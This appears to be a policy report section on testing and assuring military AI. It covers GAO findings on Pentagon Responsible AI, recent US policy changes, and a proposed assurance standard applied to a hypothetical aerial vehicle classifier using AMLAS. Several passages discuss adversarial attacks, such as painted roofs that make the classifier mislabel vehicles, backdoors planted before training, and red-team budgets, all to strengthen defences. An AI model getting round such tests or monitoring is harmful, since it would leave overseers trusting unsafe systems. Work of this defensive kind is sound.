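According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent said contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Sandia's assessors rated access to the model and its data as critical for adversarial tests, so a force that buys a proprietary model without that access may be unable to run the tests its own rules call for.

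Military Times reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help with these problems, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 pathway were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had problems during that gap that collaboration could have eased.

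The GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, and the department agreed with both recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations. One of these, which an earlier GAO report listed as still open, was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. Neither of the new recommendations would set a standard for testing or monitoring, so the department could carry out both and still leave programme staff unsure whether anyone will monitor their systems.

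Ten cases are too few to describe the department, and the GAO cautions against generalising from them because they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show whether the emphasis on speed made matters worse, although the GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. The survey does show that a programme could still lack aligned requirements or a known plan for monitoring more than four years after the department issued the tenets.

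The department may also struggle to learn from its own AI purchases. GAO found in a separate review that defence policy did not require officials to collect lessons from these purchases, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights were useful. A force that does not own the data its system collects after fielding may be unable to use that data to monitor or retrain the system.

### Changes under way

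Directive 3000.09 may soon change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September, so anyone applying the 2023 wording should check whether a newer text has replaced it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A small change in the definition could determine whether a weapon needs senior approval.

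NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a version of a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

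Hegseth's memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September, shows how the department may treat test evidence when it wants to move fast. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must use existing test results from elsewhere in the government when commanders face the same threat. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". In November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had since issued a corrected copy.

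Sharing results makes sense for a fixed radar or gun, whose behaviour engineers can largely predict at a new site. But to a learned detector, the same enemy drone may look different against snow, or among seabirds at a coastal base, even though the threat and the configuration have not changed. An approver who treated the new site as the same use could rely on a test result that no longer held. The memorandum also allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk. These could suit learning systems better than permanent approvals if approvers use the time limits to demand fresh evidence.

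Responsibility for testing may also move. On 30 September Hegseth began Project Agincourt, a plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the plan includes a new way of buying systems, with rapid testing and fielding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. Whether this would improve testing depends on how independent the command's testers are from the officers who want the systems. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support for the command as uncertain.

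## What an adequate standard would demand

Current military rules mostly let each programme decide how much evidence is enough and how long it stays valid. A stricter standard can start from the five assumptions behind using a test score to predict field performance: the test items are independent, test conditions match field conditions, no opponent interferes, the system has not changed since the test, and there were enough trials. For each assumption, the standard should require developers either to show that it holds or to restrict the system to uses where it matters less.

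### Nine requirements

The table applies nine requirements to the hypothetical vehicle classifier.

| Requirement | Premise | Evidence that would satisfy it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated operating envelope | Matching conditions | A list of permitted terrain, light, season, height, camera and vehicle types, with a way to detect each limit in flight | Whether a condition missing from the list matters |
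| Data splits that match the claim | Independence | Records showing that training and test data share no flight, and no site or vehicle if the claim covers new ones | Links between images that the records miss |
| Tests in held-out conditions | Matching conditions | A separate score, with its margin of error, for each place, season and recent month that developers kept out of training | Performance in places nobody has flown over, and on the first day of a war |
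| Adaptive red-teaming | No opponent | Success rates from an outside team that knows the defences and declares its access, time, computing and permitted changes | What an opponent with a larger budget or a better idea could do |
| Trial counts tied to severity | Enough trials | Enough flights to bring the upper limit on each type of failure below the rate the force can accept | Failures rarer than that limit |
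| Provenance of data and models | No opponent, unchanged system | A record of where every dataset and starting model came from, and a checksum (a code that changes if the file does) for the version on the aircraft | Tampering that happened before the records begin |
| Retest triggers and evidence expiry | Unchanged system, matching conditions | An approval that lapses on a stated date, or earlier after a listed event such as retraining or a move to a new theatre | Harmful changes that fit none of the listed events |
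| Monitoring with a named owner | Unchanged system, matching conditions | Logged alarms, regular checks of randomly chosen vehicles, and an officer with the power to withdraw the classifier | Errors on vehicles that nobody investigates |
| Independent judgement | All five | A signed assessment from people who neither built the classifier nor gain from fielding it | Mistakes that developers and assessors share |

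Most of these depend on good records and a willingness to test in awkward places. The hardest part is running enough trials before the evidence expires. Suppose the air force plans *N* missions in that time and accepts a 10 per cent chance of at least one serious failure across all of them. If *p* is the chance of a serious failure on one mission, then (1 − *p*)^*N* must be at least 0.9. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from *n* test flights without a failure, the air force needs:

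*n*/*N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The air force must therefore fly about 28 test flights for every planned mission, or 5,687 flights for 200 missions. For a milder failure, such as sending a second aircraft to look at a farm truck, it might accept an even chance of at least one such failure. It would then need 4.3 test flights per mission, or 865 in total.

Few forces could fly that often, so they have to make failures less harmful. If a person catches nine out of ten serious errors before anyone acts on them, the number of flights needed falls from 5,687 to about 570. But the standard must then require evidence of how many errors the person catches.

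Testers also need a common way to state what the attackers could do. National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a taxonomy of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025. Using the taxonomy's terms would make red-team reports easier to compare, though testers would still have to decide how large a budget to assume the enemy has.

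Testing cannot remove all uncertainty. Richard and colleagues recommend that forces manage what remains by setting expiry conditions and assigning an owner, so that they keep reviewing the decision to field a system. Without an owner, aircraft may keep flying after the expiry date.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The standard must also specify how these pieces of evidence fit together. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. In each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a diagram of claims, assumptions and evidence with blanks for the details of their system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a self-driving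 car that must recognise stop signs.

Stage 1, scoping, starts with the accidents that the component could cause. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many camera frames the car needs to react in time. In the example, they decide that the detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

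In stage 2, engineers turn the three original requirements into ones they can measure on the model. The example sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model must also reach this score in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A model might score above 0.90 and still miss too many signs, so engineers have to show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

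Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The images in the example come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They also add artificial images because too few real ones show heavy rain. Hawkins and colleagues show that completeness quickly becomes impractical, since 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations to cover. They also show that labels matter, citing a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors once specialists had settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

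This stage produces three datasets. The developers use one to build the model and another to test it internally. They never see the third, the verification data, which is collected by a team with a different mindset that looks for realistic conditions that might make the model fail.

In stage 4, the developers train candidate models, choose one and log their reasons. Cross-validation appears only here, as one of several ways to limit overfitting.

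Stage 5 is verification. Testers independent of the developers run the chosen model on the hidden data. The more critical the model, the more independent they should be. Where possible, they add mathematical proofs. In the stop sign example, they increase simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that level with the fog the car is likely to meet. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof covering only tiny pixel changes shows little about how the model performs in rain.

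In stage 6, engineers install the model and record what they have assumed about its hardware and surroundings. They rerun the tests on the onboard computer, since its lighter software may make the model less accurate. While the model is in use, monitors check whether the assumptions still hold. For example, if a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car hands control back to the driver when the light fades.

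People also have to watch for signs that the original requirements were wrong. When hospitals began to use an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its assessors found a hazard that their first analysis had missed. The system could make a correct diagnosis but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map.

AMLAS addresses distribution shift through the environment description in stage 1, the robustness requirements in stage 2 and the monitors in stage 6, all of which depend on engineers predicting what will change. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge open questions about how to define precise measures, how to justify the data from a safety perspective, and how to keep verification evidence valid throughout a system's life. An air force could follow every stage for its classifier and still have no rule for deciding when the desert result is no longer valid.

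The method is less useful for assuring systems against attack. It covers security requirements only where they affect safety, and treats adversarial behaviour as one of several sources of faulty inputs, such as sensor noise. The verification team tries to break the model, but AMLAS does not require it to adapt its attacks to the defences or to state an attack budget. A team could therefore follow the method by collecting difficult images of fog and dusk, without testing whether an adversary could fool the model by painting a roof.

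It also leaves engineers to judge whether their trials are independent. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector is right in 80 per cent of frames, and the car compensates for errors by voting over several frames. A majority vote over five independent frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But if the same low sun blinds the camera in all five, the vote is no better than a single frame.

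### A claims-based process for the Pentagon

AMLAS covers one component. The process that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025 covers the whole AI-enabled system and the organisation around it. Its top-level claim is that the system meets their definition of assurance. The work has three phases:

1. In the preparation phase, developers describe the mission, the system and foreseeable misuse. They divide the top-level claim into smaller ones, decide what evidence each needs and who will review it, and plan how to maintain assurance after fielding.
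2. To establish assurance, they assess the system, fix the problems they find and check the fixes. They repeat this until the designated reviewers accept the case.
3. To maintain assurance, the programme monitors the system, controls changes such as retraining, and investigates incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a risk that nobody anticipated.

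The main advantage of a single argument is that it covers risks that separate offices would miss. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot. A cyber team tests its software for familiar vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve it, but neither has checked whether an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously.

Kapusta and colleagues treat drift and adversarial inputs as risks that developers must assess, which makes their process a better starting point for military use than AMLAS. But it leaves most of the detail to each organisation, prescribing no acceptable level of performance or risk, no test methods, and no division of roles. A programme could meet it with a yearly reassessment of a classifier whose results last two months, or with a single afternoon of red-teaming. They acknowledge that practical use will need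 more detail.

A force could use AMLAS to produce the evidence about the model, and use the Pentagon process to manage reviews, changes and incidents. It would still have to set the trial counts, the attackers' budget and the expiry date.

The combined case would hold only while its assumptions do. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, give the example of a computer that answers requests. Engineers can prove that it will always respond within a maximum delay if requests arrive no faster than a stated rate. An opponent can defeat the guarantee by flooding the computer with requests. They argue that systems in contested environments need alternatives for when an opponent breaks an assumption on purpose. A force may need to monitor the assumptions and prepare backups,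 tactics and training. An opponent can't change the time of day, but smoke might darken the classifier's images as much as dusk does.

### An assurance case for the vehicle classifier

Suppose the developers freeze the classifier. As soon as the last training data are collected, the air force spends two weeks flying 45 missions over desert and 5 over snow, all in daylight, and collects 200 new images on each mission. Analysts take two more weeks to label the images. The classifier labels 97 per cent of the desert images and 60 per cent of the snow images correctly, as it did in the earlier tests. If the approval lapses two months after the last training data were collected, the commander has one month left to use the classifier.

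The deliberately modest top claim is that, for the next month, over desert and in daylight, the classifier is good enough to show analysts where military vehicles may be, provided that an analyst checks every military label before anyone acts on it. The air force requires that at least 85 per cent of labels be correct and that, after the analysts' check, no more than 5 per cent of civilian vehicles still be labelled military.

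The table sets out the argument, using the earlier assumptions that the within-flight correlation is 0.3 and that accuracy falls by 4 points a month. Half of the desert images show civilian vehicles.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of labels are correct | 97% on 45 new flights, with a 95% interval of about 93 to 99 | A further loss of 7 points by the expiry date leaves the lower limit at about 86 | The enemy may bring new vehicles |
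| At most 5% of civilian vehicles keep a military label | In a replay, analysts corrected 115 of 135 wrong military labels, leaving 20 among 4,500 civilian images | The upper limit is about 3.4%, and ageing adds about 1 point | Tired analysts may catch fewer errors |
| Crews see no labels outside the envelope | Software hid the labels in all 20 trials at dusk or over mapped snow | The trials used the software that will fly | A failure rate of up to 14% is still possible |
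| The aircraft carries the tested version | The checksum matches, and the onboard computer gives the same labels on the test images | Any later change to the file would change the checksum | Someone may have planted a backdoor before training |

The air force tests the analysts while they can see the classifier's labels because their accuracy without the labels would not be a reliable guide to their accuracy with them. Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people rated machine advice as worse than human advice, whatever its quality, but followed the machine advice more often. They also describe programs that warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Such a program may not go through formal approval because the doctor makes the decision, yet it changes the doctor's judgement.

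The case must also address attack. In the earlier example, painted roofs made the classifier label 200 of 500 military vehicles as civilian. The human check doesn't catch these errors, because analysts review only the military labels. The air force must therefore narrow the claim. Analysts may treat a military label as a reason to look more closely, but nobody may treat the absence of military labels as a sign that an area is clear.

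Over snow, the case fails at its first supporting claim. The 60 per cent score has an interval of about 37 to 79 per cent, so even the upper end is below the required 85. More snow flights would narrow the interval but would probably confirm the failure. Analysts could compensate only by checking every vehicle themselves, and the classifier would then save them no work.

The evidence also does not support the original, stronger claim that this classifier labels at most one in a hundred civilian vehicles as military. Over desert it mislabelled 135 of 4,500, or 3 per cent. With the human check the rate was 0.4 per cent, but 45 flights are too few to show that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that would take about 92 desert flights on which no wrong military label survived the check. The air force could use the classifier to choose which vehicles to look at again, but would need much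 more evidence before letting its labels guide an attack.

### Burden and delay

Critics of strict assurance say it would stop useful systems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. Producing that evidence is a lot of work for a single component, and developers who retrain a classifier every two months would have to repeat much of it each time.

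Part of the answer is to match the burden of assurance to the harm a failure could cause. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter assurance case where conventional components provide a backup. Kapusta and colleagues want programmes to reuse existing documents, and they expect clear criteria and approval points to speed up fielding. In the classifier's case, fifty flights were enough for a tool that tells analysts where to look, and the paperwork for the next version could reuse the same claims and argument.

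This answer is weaker for systems that act alone and can cause serious harm. The standard would block some good systems of this kind, because no force can fly 28 test flights for every mission. Limiting what a system is able to do could reduce the loss, but some worthwhile uses would still have to wait. Forces should accept this loss openly, because the alternative is to let untested systems take the same actions with no way to tell the good ones from the bad in advance.

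A related objection is that opponents will not wait. Kroll and Berzins note that a US national commission called for rapid adoption of AI to preserve the country's military advantage. They reply that adopting fragile or misbehaving AI could erode that advantage.

Which side is right depends on what a failure costs and how long the tests take. Suppose the force would use the classifier for *H* months if it fielded it at once, and that testing would take *d* of those months. It has a probability *q* of working. Each month with a working classifier is worth *b*, and each month with a failing one costs *c*. Fielding at once is then worth *H*[*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*] on average. If tests would reveal any failure, testing first is worth (*H* − *d*)*qb*. Testing first is therefore better when:

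*H*(1 − *q*)*c* > *dqb*

With *H* at two months, *d* at half a month and *q* at 80 per cent, this reduces to *c* > *b*, so testing is worthwhile whenever a failing classifier does more harm in a month than a working one does good. If the tests took six weeks, the harm would have to be more than three times the good. The objection is therefore strongest when tests are slow and a tool's failures do little harm, and weakest for weapons. The formula assumes that a failing system stays in use for the full period. A force that could detect failures and withdraw the system within days would have a better case for fielding early.

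### Comparison with people

Human operators also make mistakes, and nobody requires a new analyst to complete 2,995 flights without an error. A standard that judged a machine against perfection could keep a worse human process in place.

AMLAS already allows engineers to set the acceptable risk by comparison with an existing system or with experts. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test on eye disease in which a model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist made the same error 20 times. The air force should measure how often its analysts mislabel vehicles without the classifier. If they wrongly label 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, a tool that reduces this to 2 per cent is an improvement, even though it does not reach 1 per cent.

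A model and a group of human analysts can have the same error rate but carry different risks, because the analysts make different mistakes, while every aircraft using the model will misread the same paint pattern. An opponent who finds one such weakness can exploit it across the fleet at once. A standard that compares models with people must therefore include results under attack as well as average results.

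The objection also points to a weakness in many assurance cases, which assume that human checks are dependable. Kroll and Berzins say that supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they grow tired of alarms, lose practice or misunderstand what the machine is doing. They cite the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain and the 2009 Air France crash. In both cases, trained crews misread signals from their own systems. A standard should accept a human check as a safeguard only when testers have measured how well it works.

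### Red-teaming, secrecy and paperwork

A red team that fails to break a system has not shown that it is safe, which leads some critics to doubt the value of red-teaming. Kroll and Berzins repeat an engineering saying that tests reveal the presence of problems "but not their absence". Under the standard, a successful attack can rule out a use, as the painted roofs ruled out using the system to declare an area clear, but a failed attack should never justify giving the system a wider role. For a dangerous action, the force needs protection that works even if the classifier is fooled, such as an enforced boundary.

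If an air force publishes its tests, opponents can practise against them and developers can tune their models to pass. Hiding the verification images, as AMLAS requires for developers, prevents much of this and still lets the method be published. Keeping general methods secret would gain little, because open literature, including the NIST taxonomy, already describes attack techniques.

The conclusions are more sensitive than the methods. An opponent who learns that the classifier is not approved for use over snow knows to move its trucks onto snow-covered ground. The air force would have to keep the operating envelope and the red-team results secret, so the public, and perhaps allies, could not check them. Kroll and Berzins suggest that audits by a trusted outside body can help convince people beyond the development team. Auditors with security clearances could examine a secret system, but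 everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

Finally, an assurance case can become paperwork that persuades the people who wrote it. Engineers who have spent months on a case want it to succeed, and experience can make them careless. Kroll and Berzins describe how small departures from safe limits come to seem normal when nothing goes wrong. They argue that the case should aim to convince a sceptical expert who can see enough of the system to judge it.

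One way to give the sceptic a formal role is to record defeaters, specific reasons why an argument might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for defeaters and for systems that adapt over time. The project team held two workshops on defeaters with people from the UK Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

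The case for the classifier includes the claim that it works over desert, but if all 45 desert flights took place over the same three training areas, the evidence does not cover desert elsewhere. The table would not show this, and the interval of 93 to 99 per cent makes the result look secure. A sceptic who raised the point could make the air force limit the approval to those three areas, or test the classifier over other desert before approving wider use.

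Defeaters help only if the reviewer who raises them has access to the data and the authority to delay approval. If the developers choose the reviewer and can dismiss any objection themselves, a list of answered defeaters could make a weak case look stronger. A standard should therefore let an independent reviewer decide when a defeater has been answered, and require the case to show which claims the developers narrowed or dropped as a result.
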